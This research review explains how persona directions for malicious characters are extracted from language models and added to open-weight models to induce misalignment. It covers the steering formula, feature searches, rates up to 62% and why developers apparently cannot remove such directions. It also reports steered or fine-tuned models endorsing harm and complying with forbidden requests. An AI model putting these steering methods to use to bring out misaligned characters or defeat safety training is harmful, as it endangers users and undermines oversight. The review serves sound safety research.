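# Using persona directions to induce misaligned characters in language models

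## What is a persona direction, and why can it be added as well as subtracted?

A persona direction is a direction in a language model's activations along which the model expresses a particular persona, meaning a character or disposition, more or less strongly. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, computes for each small piece of text it produces. Researchers have found that shifting these numbers one way makes a model answer more like a malicious villain, for example, and that shifting them the opposite way makes it answer less like one. They have mostly looked for such directions to suppress bad characters by subtracting them, but adding the same direction strengthens the character, and anyone who downloads a model can do either.

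### Where the characters come from

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, with speakers who include doctors, forum trolls, film villains and customer-service staff. Predicting what any of them will say next is hard without some internal record of what sort of speaker is talking. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the second stage, post-training, as teaching the model to play one character in particular, the helpful and harmless Assistant.

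The other characters stay in the model after post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published snapshots from its training run. They could extract working directions, including one for an evil character, from a snapshot taken 0.22% of the way through pretraining, and directions from early snapshots still steered the finished chatbot. They interpret this as post-training strengthening or weakening characters that formed during pretraining. Lu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing hundreds of roles inside three models. The roles differed mainly in their distance from the Assistant, and Lu and colleagues concluded that post-training ties a model to the Assistant only loosely.

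Much of the interest in misaligned characters comes from an unexpected result of fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that adapts a finished model to a task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on computer code with security holes. It then gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to code, and sometimes argued for enslaving humans. Researchers now use the term "emergent misalignment" for broad misbehavior that follows training on narrow harmful data. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, that model listed robbing a bank first, while the original model had listed freelance work first.

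Nobody trained that model to suggest bank robbery as a career. OpenAI's researchers favor the explanation that the fine-tuning strengthened a character the model already had, one who would give bad advice about cars and many other subjects. If that is right, something inside the model should correspond to the character, and researchers should be able to find it.

### Activations as points, characters as directions

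A model processes text through a stack of layers. Each piece of text has a list of numbers, usually thousands long, and each layer adds its result to the list before passing it on. The list is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Directions in this space often carry meaning. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the idea back to Word2vec, an early system that turned words into vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" came out close to "queen". The claim about personas extends this idea to character traits and to the activations of a much larger model. To measure how strongly a trait is present, one treats the activation as a point and drops a perpendicular from it to the line along the trait's direction. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the place where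 the perpendicular lands reflects how prominent the feature is at that moment.

With three numbers in place of thousands, one can do this by hand. Let the activation be h = (4, 1, 0) and let the direction for some persona be v = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The direction has length 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so the component of h along v is just their dot product:

h · v = 4 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6

The persona is faintly present. The direction mixes the second and third entries of the list, so no single entry represents the villain persona. In a real model it mixes thousands of entries, which is why nobody finds it by checking them one at a time.

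### Two ways to find the direction

The more direct method compares averages. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced it for character traits in 2025, along with the term "persona vector" for the stored direction, and later work has largely kept their procedure. The model answers a set of questions under instructions to show a trait, and answers them again under instructions to show the opposite. A second model, acting as judge, scores the answers, so that the researchers can throw out those that failed to show what they were meant to show or that made no sense. The researchers then average the activations within each group and subtract:

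v = (average activation with the trait) − (average activation without it)

The questions are the same in both groups, so subtracting one average from the other should roughly cancel what the activations encode about the subject matter and leave the difference in character. Suppose the activations average (4, 4, 4) for the villainous answers and (4, 1, 0) for the harmless ones. The difference is (0, 3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) from the example above.

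Subtraction keeps every difference between the groups, including unwanted ones. If the villain is also long-winded, some long-windedness goes into the vector. For a related reason, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) caution in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* that a vector which steers successfully need not be the unique or complete representation of its trait. The method also requires a model that will answer in character. When they tried it on gpt-oss-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model, the model refused to produce any answers as an evil character, so there was nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned relative of the model still had an effect, so the trait was not inaccessible.

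The other method starts from a model that has already gone wrong and works back to the character. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large stock:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, and each f is the amount of that feature in the current activation. For any piece of text, nearly all the amounts are zero. Researchers want this sparsity because a feature that is rarely active has a fair chance of representing something a person can recognize.

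In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) built an autoencoder with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. They ran the model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen, and examined the top thousand. They interpreted the features only after ranking them, by searching ordinary text for the passages that activated each one. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a fictional schemer. They named it the "toxic persona".

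Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open-weight models with a better comparison. They compared each misaligned model with a counterpart fine-tuned on good answers in the same field, to exclude features that rose only because the training data was about medicine or law. They also found that how much a feature rose did not correlate with how well it steered the model. The ranking therefore only supplies candidates, and each one still has to be tested by steering the model with it.

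The first method starts with a named trait and ends with a direction, while the second starts with a change in behavior and ends with a name. The difference hardly matters for what follows, because both methods produce a list of numbers as long as the activation, so a researcher can add the list to it.

### The steering formula and its sign

Steering means doing that addition while the model runs. The model's weights, the fixed numbers that training has set, stay as they were. At a chosen point in the computation, and for each piece of text, one replaces the activation h with

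h' = h + a·v

where v is the persona vector and a is the steering strength. If v points from "without the trait" towards "with the trait", a positive a pushes the model towards the persona and a negative a pushes it away. The later layers then carry on from h' as if it were what the earlier layers had produced.

In the toy example, with a strength of 5 in either direction:

| Operation | New activation | Component along v |
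|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | (4, 1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Add 5v | (4, 4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Subtract 5v | (4, −2, −4) | −4.4 |
| Erase the component (subtract 0.6v) | (4, 0.64, −0.48) | 0 |

The first entry never changes because v has a zero there. More generally, steering does not change any component at right angles to the direction. Adding 5v gives exactly (4, 4, 4), the average of the villainous answers, as expected from how v was computed.

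Subtracting a persona direction removes a fixed amount, which can push the value well below zero, the point where the persona is absent. In this example it falls to −4.4. Erasing the direction instead removes however much is present and leaves zero, so there is no strength to choose and no way to reverse the sign to add the persona. Refusal ablation, which disables a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, is an erasure of this kind.

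The strength of 5 means little by itself. A strength of 1 would have had the same effect with the undivided vector (0, 3, 4), and activations may be many times larger in one model than in another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore express strength as a fraction of the typical size of the activations in the model they are steering.

The formula allows either sign, and researchers who work on defenses use both. Lambert's textbook lists several protective uses of persona vectors. One is to monitor the component along v for a warning sign before the model starts its answer. Another is to *add* the unwanted vector during fine-tuning. Because the added vector already moves the model in that direction, the training data pushes it there less, and the unwanted change in character does not become part of the weights.

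The autoencoder method goes further by testing both addition and subtraction. Wang and colleagues counted a feature as causally relevant if adding it made the original model misbehave more and subtracting it made the misaligned model misbehave less. Passing this test therefore shows that adding the feature brings out the bad character.

Steering is also closely related to the fine-tuning that first exposed these characters. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple form of fine-tuning can learn to add one constant vector to the activations at every step. If that vector is a multiple of the persona vector, fine-tuning does exactly what the formula does, but it requires a dataset and a training run, which steering doesn't need.

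### Who can change a model's activations

Working with persona directions requires access to a model's activations, which most people who use language models don't have. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Users can ask such a model to play a villain, which may or may not work, but they can't access its activations. The paper's definition of an open-weight model requires the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. People who have these can run the model on their own machines and read or overwrite any activation.

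Access to a model can also be partial. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts the access that companies give outside testers into black-box (send questions, read answers), grey-box (see some of the internals) and white-box (full access, including activations and the ability to fine-tune). It also describes arrangements in which a tester uses some of the deeper tools through a company's interface without holding the weights. A company could in principle let its customers steer a hosted model this way. It would decide which directions to offer, and it could monitor their use and switch the service off, which it couldn't do with a copy on somebody else's computer.

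Company staff can steer their own models, as OpenAI's researchers did with GPT-4o. But an outsider could not use their toxic persona vector to change the hosted GPT-4o, and the vector would not fit an unrelated downloadable model either, because two separately trained models arrange their activations differently. Vectors do carry over between closely related models, such as an early snapshot and the finished model. A published vector is therefore useful mainly to people who hold the weights of the model it came from, or of a closely related one.

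### The dual-use argument

A tool is dual-use if it serves harmful ends as well as good ones. For persona vectors the argument is short:

1. Someone has a vector v, and subtracting it makes a model express a misaligned persona less.
2. Adding v takes the same numbers and the same operation, with the sign changed.
3. That person can change the activations of a model that v fits.
4. In that model, adding v brings the persona out.
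5. So that person can bring the misaligned persona out.

The second step is arithmetic, and the third requires access to the model's activations, which an open-weight model provides. The fourth is an empirical claim. A model's behavior depends on how the remaining layers process the altered activation, so adding +5 and −5 need not have opposite effects, even though the sums in the toy example are symmetric. Before running the experiment, we can say only that a vector that suppresses a persona may also induce it.

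OpenAI reports that adding the toxic persona vector to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and that subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. Subtraction worked almost completely on the model trained on insecure code and less well on the one trained on bad legal advice. The researchers call the method a "blunt instrument", and adding the vector made answers less coherent, meaning less readable and relevant. At strengths high enough to produce misalignment, some answers were garbled or stopped short.

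Reversing a vector that makes a model behave better does not always produce a malicious character. The result depends on what the opposite direction represents. Pushing a model towards the Assistant along the axis that Lu and colleagues found reinforces helpful and harmless behavior. Pushing it the other way makes it more willing to identify as someone else, and at extreme strengths often gives it a mystical, theatrical manner of speaking. This makes the model easier to talk into a bad role, but the opposite of the Assistant is apparently not a malicious character.

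Adding and subtracting a persona vector are also tested on different models. A well-behaved model expresses very little of a misaligned persona, so subtracting the vector has almost nothing to remove. Researchers therefore have to test suppression on a model that is already misaligned, while they test induction on one that is not. Vetter and colleagues ran both tests and found that how strongly a feature induced misalignment did not predict how strongly it could suppress it. In two of their four models, the features that induced the most misbehavior failed to restore good behavior consistently across the fine-tuned versions. They suggest that subtraction works best when the feature matches whatever is driving that particular model's misalignment.

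This offers little reassurance about misuse, since the features that failed to suppress misalignment could still induce it. The dual-use argument depends on good suppressors also being good inducers, and finding that some good inducers are poor suppressors is only weak evidence against that.

Another reason for doubt is that a trait may not have one fixed direction. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* describes extracting vectors for the same traits while the model played different characters. The vectors differed materially, and so did the effects of steering with them. A vector measured on the default Assistant may therefore fit less well once the model is no longer playing that character. This is a bigger problem for suppressing a persona than for inducing one, because models that need suppression have already stopped playing the Assistant, while induction starts from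 the Assistant, where most of these vectors were measured.

Many published vectors have been properly tested in only one direction. Zeng and colleagues studied 53 traits in two models and argue that persona vectors don't work equally well in both directions, because traits that a model already shows strongly, such as patience, barely respond when one adds more. They did not systematically test negative strengths, so it is unknown how far the same vector would reduce most of those traits.

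## How reliably does adding the direction produce a misaligned character?

Across four studies and about a dozen models, adding a direction to a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers at rates from under 3% to 62%. Much of that spread comes from how the researchers chose the direction and how they counted misaligned answers. In the two studies that searched through many directions and kept the best, researchers found one that worked in each of the five models they tried. A single direction chosen without such a search often has a much weaker effect.

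### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o 44 questions that could draw out misaligned answers. Some ask for advice on everyday problems, such as a hangover or a shortage of money, and others ask what the model would do as ruler of the world. A GPT-4o grader rated how evil each answer was from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. If a question invites the model to wish for power, the wish counts as misaligned only if the answer endorses getting or using the power harmfully. The researchers threw out any answer that was garbled, off topic, absurd or a refusal, and drew another.

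Unsteered GPT-4o scored 0% for misalignment, and adding the toxic persona feature raised its score to 57%. This is close to the scores of versions fine-tuned on 6,000 answers containing bad advice, which ranged from 56% to 71%. The version fine-tuned on insecure code scored 20%.

The 57% figure is for the most effective feature found in a long search. The researchers steered GPT-4o with each of 1,000 candidate features and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. They then tuned the steering strength for each, taking the strongest setting that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The effect drops quickly even among the final ten features. The second and third, both connected with sarcasm, gave 43% and 38%, and the last five gave less than 10% each.

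The steered model answered as a recognizable character, which Wang and colleagues describe as "comically evil". On a wider set of tests, it recommended illegal acts 54% of the time, but it got no more facts wrong than before steering, and it complied with openly harmful requests about as often as the unsteered model (11% against 10%). The models fine-tuned on bad advice got facts wrong in at least 61% of cases. Steering with the feature seems to produce a villain's opinions and ambitions without the incompetence that fine-tuning on bad advice also causes.

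The same comparison of GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning also identifies features that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports tests on the thousand whose activity fell most. The feature with the largest drop responds to clear explanatory writing, and most strongly to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the researchers called it the "assistant persona". Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent. This was more effective than subtracting the toxic persona.

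Subtracting the assistant features from a healthy GPT-4o mostly did not make it misbehave. Many of the features that were best at repairing misaligned models did little to misalign a healthy one, and a second model described the answers steered away from the assistant persona as "creative, abstract, and whimsical". OpenAI concludes that the toxic features drive misalignment while the assistant features protect against it. Lu and colleagues likewise got odd but not malicious behavior when they pushed models away from the Assistant.

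How the features were selected may explain part of the asymmetry. Wang and colleagues picked the assistant features for how well they repair a model and the toxic features for how well they corrupt one, and they warn that this biases any comparison of how well the two kinds repair. The same bias should affect a comparison of how well they corrupt. Still, adding or subtracting a helpful-assistant vector looks like a poor way to produce a misaligned character.

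### Single features in four open-weight models

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the GPT-4o experiment, so it matters more for misuse whether adding the direction works on models that anyone can download. Vetter and colleagues tried it on four such models, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, giving 240 answers per condition. A judge model scored every answer out of 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, and the researchers again accepted only strengths that left at most 10% of answers incoherent.

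The researchers read short descriptions of the features that harmful fine-tuning had amplified, and chose only about 30 per model to steer with, all with descriptions that mentioned things like manipulation, mockery or attempts to free the model from its rules.

| Model | Features tried | Features that induced misalignment | Rate with the best feature | Highest rate after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
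| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. In both Gemma models, adding one feature produced misaligned answers more often than fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security data did. The Llama result is less clear, because the paper's summary gives a lower fine-tuning figure (22.9%) than its detailed results do. With that lower figure, steering is slightly ahead. With 240 answers, chance alone can move a rate by five or six percentage points either way, which is enough to explain the Llama gap under either figure but far too little to explain the gap in Gemma 3.

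As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 features per model, drawn at random from the same pool of amplified features. In the three models for which they report averages, a random feature's best result averaged 0.06% in Gemma 2, 0.06% in Llama and 0.20% in Qwen, while the hand-picked features averaged 4.6%, 2.2% and 3.3%. This suggests that disturbing a model's activations is not enough by itself to explain the misalignment. The averages for the hand-picked features are still low because four out of five of them failed. A researcher should therefore expect any one promising feature to fail, but can expect to find one that works by testing thirty with an automatic judge.

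Two other results make the positive findings more believable. First, Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen had reported three of the four Llama features that worked, and one of the Qwen features, in 2025 after selecting features by a different method. Second, the answers had a consistent character for each feature, though it differed between features, so a "misaligned persona" can evidently be any of several quite different characters. With its best feature added, Gemma 3 called itself a "harmful assistant" and proposed cruel plans in cynical language, sometimes with a disclaimer that they were hypothetical. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced a megalomaniac, a moralist with rigid views on how men and women should live, and a rabble-rouser.

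### Vectors taken from a fine-tuned model

Researchers can compute a direction directly instead of searching for one. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open-weight models on insecure code. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions of each model the same requests, subtracted the original's average activations from the fine-tuned version's, and added the resulting vector to the original model. This vector contains whatever the fine-tuning changed, which may or may not be a misaligned character.

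Their tests also differ from those above. StrongREJECT is a set of 313 forbidden requests that a safe model should refuse, and HEx-PHI is a set of 300 harmful instructions. The rate is the share of all requests that received an answer both harmful and coherent. These are the results on StrongREJECT:

| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original with the vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
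| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering scored higher than fine-tuning in all six models on both StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. On HEx-PHI, Qwen3.5-27B went from 0% to 28.7% after fine-tuning and 35.3% under steering. That model's margin on StrongREJECT was only eleven answers out of 313, which could easily be luck, but luck is less likely to explain the same ordering in six models on two benchmarks.

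The last two rows are odd because fine-tuning did not make Gemma or Llama any worse on StrongREJECT, but steering with vectors taken from the fine-tuned versions did. One possible reason is that steering can add the difference at a multiple of its natural size, which would amplify a change too small to show after fine-tuning alone. Models fine-tuned on code also tend to put code into answers that don't need it, and the steered models did this less. Cao and colleagues scored this habit out of 100, and among Qwen3.5-27B's harmful answers on StrongREJECT, the average was 40 for the fine-tuned model and 11 for the steered one.

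The results of Cao and colleagues are good evidence that adding a vector makes models behave harmfully, but weaker evidence that it brings out a persona. StrongREJECT measures whether a model helps with forbidden requests, so a model that had merely stopped refusing, a known side effect of steering, would score high without expressing any villainous opinions. Conversely, GPT-4o with the toxic persona expressed plenty of villainous opinions but complied with forbidden requests hardly more than before.

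Results for Qwen3.5-27B are also evidence that the content of the vector matters. Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure with secure code, which is harmless, and added the resulting vector at the same strength and in the same place. It gave 0% on both benchmarks. All 313 answers on StrongREJECT and 299 of the 300 on HEx-PHI passed the coherence test, so the model was not just producing nonsense. By contrast, vectors from harmful medical, financial and sports advice all raised the rate above the original model's.

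The control model, fine-tuned on secure code, scored 9.9% on StrongREJECT and 15% on HEx-PHI, so the harmless training had weakened its refusals somewhat. Adding the vector from secure code did not reproduce this effect, so the average difference in activations evidently failed to capture it. The vector from insecure code might also miss part of the change caused by fine-tuning.

### Strength, misalignment and coherence

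Cao and colleagues also added the direction to Qwen3.5-27B at five strengths. From weakest to strongest, 0.3%, 8.6%, 37.4%, 12.8% and 0% of answers were both harmful and coherent. The drop at the two highest strengths doesn't by itself show that the model became safe again, because harmful answers that are incoherent aren't counted.

The coherence scores show that the model lost the ability to write coherent answers at high strengths, rather than going back to refusing harmful requests. At the weakest strength, all 313 answers passed the coherence test, with an average score of 94 out of 100, and only one was harmful. At the fourth strength, 63 passed. At the strongest, four passed and the average score was 4. The recorded examples from the two strongest settings are strings of repeated formatting markers or almost empty text.

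The curve is easier to understand as a product of two shares:

harmful and coherent answers = (share that are coherent) × (share of coherent answers that are harmful)

At the fourth strength, 63 of the 313 answers (20%) still made sense, and 40 of those 63 (63%) were harmful, so 12.8% of all answers were both coherent and harmful. Strengthening the persona raises the harmful share of the coherent answers for a while, but eventually most answers stop making sense, so the overall percentage rises and then falls.

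Strong steering may make a model incoherent because the added direction swamps the rest of the activation. Suppose the 4 in the previous section's toy activation, (4, 1, 0), records what the sentence is about. Adding the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) at a strength of 500 gives (4, 301, 400). The 4 is unchanged, but most models rescale an activation to a standard length before the next layer processes it, and the 4 now makes up less than 1% of that length, down from 97%. The later layers therefore receive an overwhelming signal for "villain" and almost no information about the question.

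Moskvoretskii and colleagues also treat the choice of strength as a trade-off between how much of a trait a model shows and how well it writes. Wang's and Vetter's groups capped incoherence at 10%, so their figures are the highest rates they found while the model still wrote mostly coherently. In their main comparison, Cao and colleagues set no such limit and used one strength for all six models. Tuning the strength for each model might have given higher rates.

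The effect of a given strength also depends on where in the model one adds the vector. The five-strength experiment used a different place from the main comparison, so its 12.8% and the table's 23.3% are not directly comparable, even though the strength was the same. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues varied only the place, or nearly so, and the rate ranged from 0.3% to 33.6%. The 33.6% appears to come from the same set-up as the 23.3%, and they do not explain the difference. This ten-point gap between two apparently identical runs is a reason not to rely on small differences anywhere in these results.

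### A transplant with a small effect

The lowest rates come from *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), whose experiments mainly used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Drake and Eberstadt took the average activations over a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers and subtracted the average over aligned answers. They then added this direction to a different model that shared only its pretraining with the first. The second model never had the fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning can't explain any misbehavior it shows.

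Averaged over three training runs, adding the transplanted direction produced 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions and 0.4% for a sentiment direction, all of the same length. The misaligned answers were spread over all eight test questions. The effect is real but small, and the average excludes a fourth training run that produced too few misaligned answers for Drake and Eberstadt to compute a direction.

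They used two models because the pretrained model could represent the direction without being able to act on it, and steering that model mostly damaged its coherence. A model can therefore contain a persona direction but have no coherent misaligned character for steering to produce, at least until further training teaches it to hold a conversation.

Drake and Eberstadt also tested removing the direction. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers about 21% of the time. Erasing the model's own persona direction as the model ran reduced this to about 10%, while erasing random directions left it near 22%. So about half of the misbehavior depended on that direction in the part of the model where they erased it.

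Steering during training can reverse the expected effect seen in the results so far. In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion parameters, away from the persona while fine-tuning it on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 24% without steering to about 50% with it. The increase appeared in all three training runs, while steering away from random directions gave misalignment rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

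Their explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. The persona helps the model give the bad advice that the training data rewards, so if the persona is continually subtracted, training has to build more of it into the weights to fit the same data. This is the reverse of the protective method described earlier, in which developers add the unwanted vector during fine-tuning.

When Drake and Eberstadt steered *towards* the persona while fine-tuning on insecure code, this neither protected the model nor harmed it, and the rate of misbehaviour was no higher than with random directions. That model barely misbehaved after training on code anyway, so there was little to protect against. Still, adding and subtracting the direction don't have equal and opposite effects, and we can't conclude that they simply swap effects during training. A developer who has seen subtraction work on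 a finished model can't assume that it will help during training. The doubling comes from one small model and one kind of data.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Where the vector came from | Test | Treatment of incoherent answers | Rate under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Best of 1,000 features | 44 open questions | Replaced with new answers | 57% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Best of 25 to 39 features per model | 8 open questions | Counted as not misaligned | 16% to 62% |
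| Cao and colleagues | Change caused by fine-tuning | 313 forbidden requests | Counted as not misaligned | 11% to 58% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Misaligned answers minus aligned answers | 8 open questions | Counted as not misaligned | 2.8% |

Differences in how the two studies measured misalignment can't explain the widest gap in the table, between 62% and 2.8%. Both used the same eight questions from Betley and colleagues' original work on emergent misalignment, and nearly the same cut-offs for alignment and coherence. Drake and Eberstadt used a different judge, but it agreed with GPT-4o about misalignment on 97.8% of 678 answers. Counting only coherent answers would not narrow the gap much. In Drake and Eberstadt's two larger samples, that raises the rate from 3.6% to 4.9% and from 3.4% to 5.2%.

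The remaining differences are the model and the vector. The 62% came from the best of 29 features in one model. The average hand-picked feature in the other three models gave between 2.2% and 4.6%, and Drake and Eberstadt's 2.8% falls inside that range. The comparison is rough, since those averages include many features that had no effect, whereas Drake and Eberstadt started from a model's actual misbehavior. But it suggests that the highest figures are high in large part because they come from the best of many vectors. They are still the relevant figures for estimating the risk of misuse, because a person who wants a misaligned model can also try many vectors and pick the best.

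In other experiments, the rate depends heavily on which answers are included. At the fourth strength in Cao and colleagues' experiment, 12.8% of all requests got a harmful and coherent answer, but 63% of the coherent answers were harmful. The treatment of refusals also matters. Wang and colleagues discarded refusals and sampled again, while on StrongREJECT a refusal counts as the right answer. A model that refused half of all questions and answered the other half as a misaligned character would score close to 100% misaligned by the first method and 50% by the second.

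The cut-off for harm also differs. Cao and colleagues counted an answer on StrongREJECT as harmful if it scored above zero, and on HEx-PHI only if it got the worst of five grades. All six steered models had higher rates on HEx-PHI despite the stricter cut-off, so the choice of requests, or the different way the models generated their answers on the two benchmarks, must have affected the rates more than the cut-off did.

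Every study used language models as judges. Vetter and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same kind of judge agreed with two human annotators on 91% and 93% of answers. That agreement is high enough to support a rate of 62%, but a rate of 3% could consist entirely of mistakes, which is why the random directions in Drake and Eberstadt's transplant are so important. Drake and Eberstadt also checked 100 of their judge's decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. Wang and colleagues read a sample of the high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

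It is harder to tell whether the questions measure anything that matters. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge a critique by Gupta and colleagues (2026), who consider the eight-question test unrealistic and sensitive to arbitrary choices such as the cut-offs. If a model responds to a question about world domination by fantasizing about it, the response shows that the model can play a misaligned character, but not what it would do in a long task with access to tools.

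The table omits vectors made by instructing a model to act out a trait, although they are the original kind of persona vector. Researchers usually test these by scoring how strongly each answer shows the trait, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for four personas, only one of which was evil. These scores cannot be converted into rates, because an average of 50 out of 100 could mean that half the answers were thoroughly evil or that all of them were a little unpleasant. Researchers also filter these vectors before steering with them. Lu and colleagues, for instance, built vectors for 240 traits and kept a trait only if enough pairs of opposite instructions moved its score by at least 50 points, which excluded traits that the model would not act out on request.

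All the open-weight models in these studies have between 4 and 32 billion parameters. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the two larger models had higher rates than the smallest, but the largest model's rates were not consistently higher than the middle one's. Vetter and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for much larger models.

### Whether a vector works beyond the character it came from

Drake and Eberstadt compared the persona directions from four kinds of harmful training data to see whether they produce the same misaligned character, and found little overlap. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, insecure code and bad medical advice overlapped by 0.27. The other five pairs, which involved financial and sports advice, overlapped by between 0.03 and 0.12. These figures are corrected for the tendency of activations in these models to point in similar directions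 anyway. Repeating the training on code with a different random start gave directions that overlapped by 0.75 to 0.84, so noise does not explain the low figures.

Each kind of bad training thus brings out a largely separate direction with a modest shared part, so removing one direction may not remove the misbehavior caused by another kind of training. When Drake and Eberstadt erased the code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, the misbehavior remained. Vetter and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Gemma 3. Subtracting the model's most powerful feature cut misalignment from 35% to 5.4% in the medical version and from 27.1% to 6.3% in the security version, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the legal version.

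Induction seems to depend less on the direction's origin. Cao and colleagues' vector from insecure code produced harmful answers in all 16 categories of request across their two benchmarks, from disinformation to financial advice, none of which has much to do with insecure code. A direction can be specific to its origin and still have broad effects, presumably because several different misaligned characters would each give harmful answers on most subjects.

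In all of these experiments, however, the researchers added the vector to a model in its ordinary state. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports differences between vectors for the same trait that were consistent across traits and characters, so a villain vector would probably be somewhat less effective on a model that is already playing another character. None of the four steering studies tested this, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

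## Can a developer hide or remove the direction before releasing the weights?

Present evidence suggests that a developer probably can't hide or remove the direction before release. Persona directions form very early in pretraining, and later safety training weakens some of them without erasing them. Even a model that refuses to play a villain can respond to a villain direction measured in another model. Developers have defenses for open-weight models, but researchers built and tested nearly all of them against other attacks, mostly fine-tuning, so it is largely unknown how well they would work against an added persona direction.

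### Why erasing the direction would not be enough

Suppose a developer finds the direction for a malicious persona and edits the weights so that the model never produces any activation along it. In the toy example, this leaves the activation at (4, 0.64, −0.48). Someone steering the model can still add the direction back, because steering changes the activations directly. Adding 5v gives (4, 3.64, 3.52), whose component along v is 5, compared with 5.6 without the edit. The edit removes only the villain component that the model produced by itself, and the later layers still respond to the direction as before.

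To block steering, the developer would have to change the layers that read the activation. A layer typically begins by multiplying the activation by a grid of weights, W. The developer could replace W with

W' = W(I − vvᵀ)

where the bracket stands for the operation of removing whatever lies along v. Then W'v = 0, so W'(h + a·v) = W'h for any steering strength a. Most models also rescale the activation first, so a very strong vector could still garble the answers, but it would no longer bring out the villain.

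This edit protects against v, but much less against other directions for the same persona. If a second direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with v, the edited layer would still receive √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 87% of the second vector's length.

Several different directions can induce the same persona. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found three directions for the evil persona in OLMo-3-7B, one each from having the pretrained model continue character descriptions, dialogues and short stories. Every pair overlapped by less than 0.5, yet each direction raised the model's average evil score from 1.6 out of 100 by 10 to 13 points. Drake and Eberstadt's directions from different kinds of harmful training data overlapped even less. A developer would have to make the model ignore all of these directions, along with any useful information they carry. None of these researchers tried such an edit, so the objection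 rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment.

### What safety training does to the direction

Moskvoretskii and colleagues first found working directions 0.22% of the way through pretraining, when the model had processed about 13 billion tokens (word fragments) out of roughly six trillion. The directions may form even earlier, but the method didn't work on earlier snapshots because their text was too incoherent or expressed the character too faintly. The evil persona was among the first to become steerable and reached its full effect almost at once, while a humorous persona had barely appeared by the end of pretraining. The researchers attribute the difference to malice being common online and easy to imitate, whereas jokes take skill.

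The direction for a persona keeps changing after that. The earliest vectors overlapped with those from the end of pretraining by only about 0.3, but they still steered the finished chatbot. To check whether any disturbance of the same size would have as much effect, the researchers added random vectors to several pretraining snapshots, and vectors computed from the same answers with the "evil" and "harmless" labels shuffled. Both had effects near zero, and the real vectors had effects three to ten times larger.

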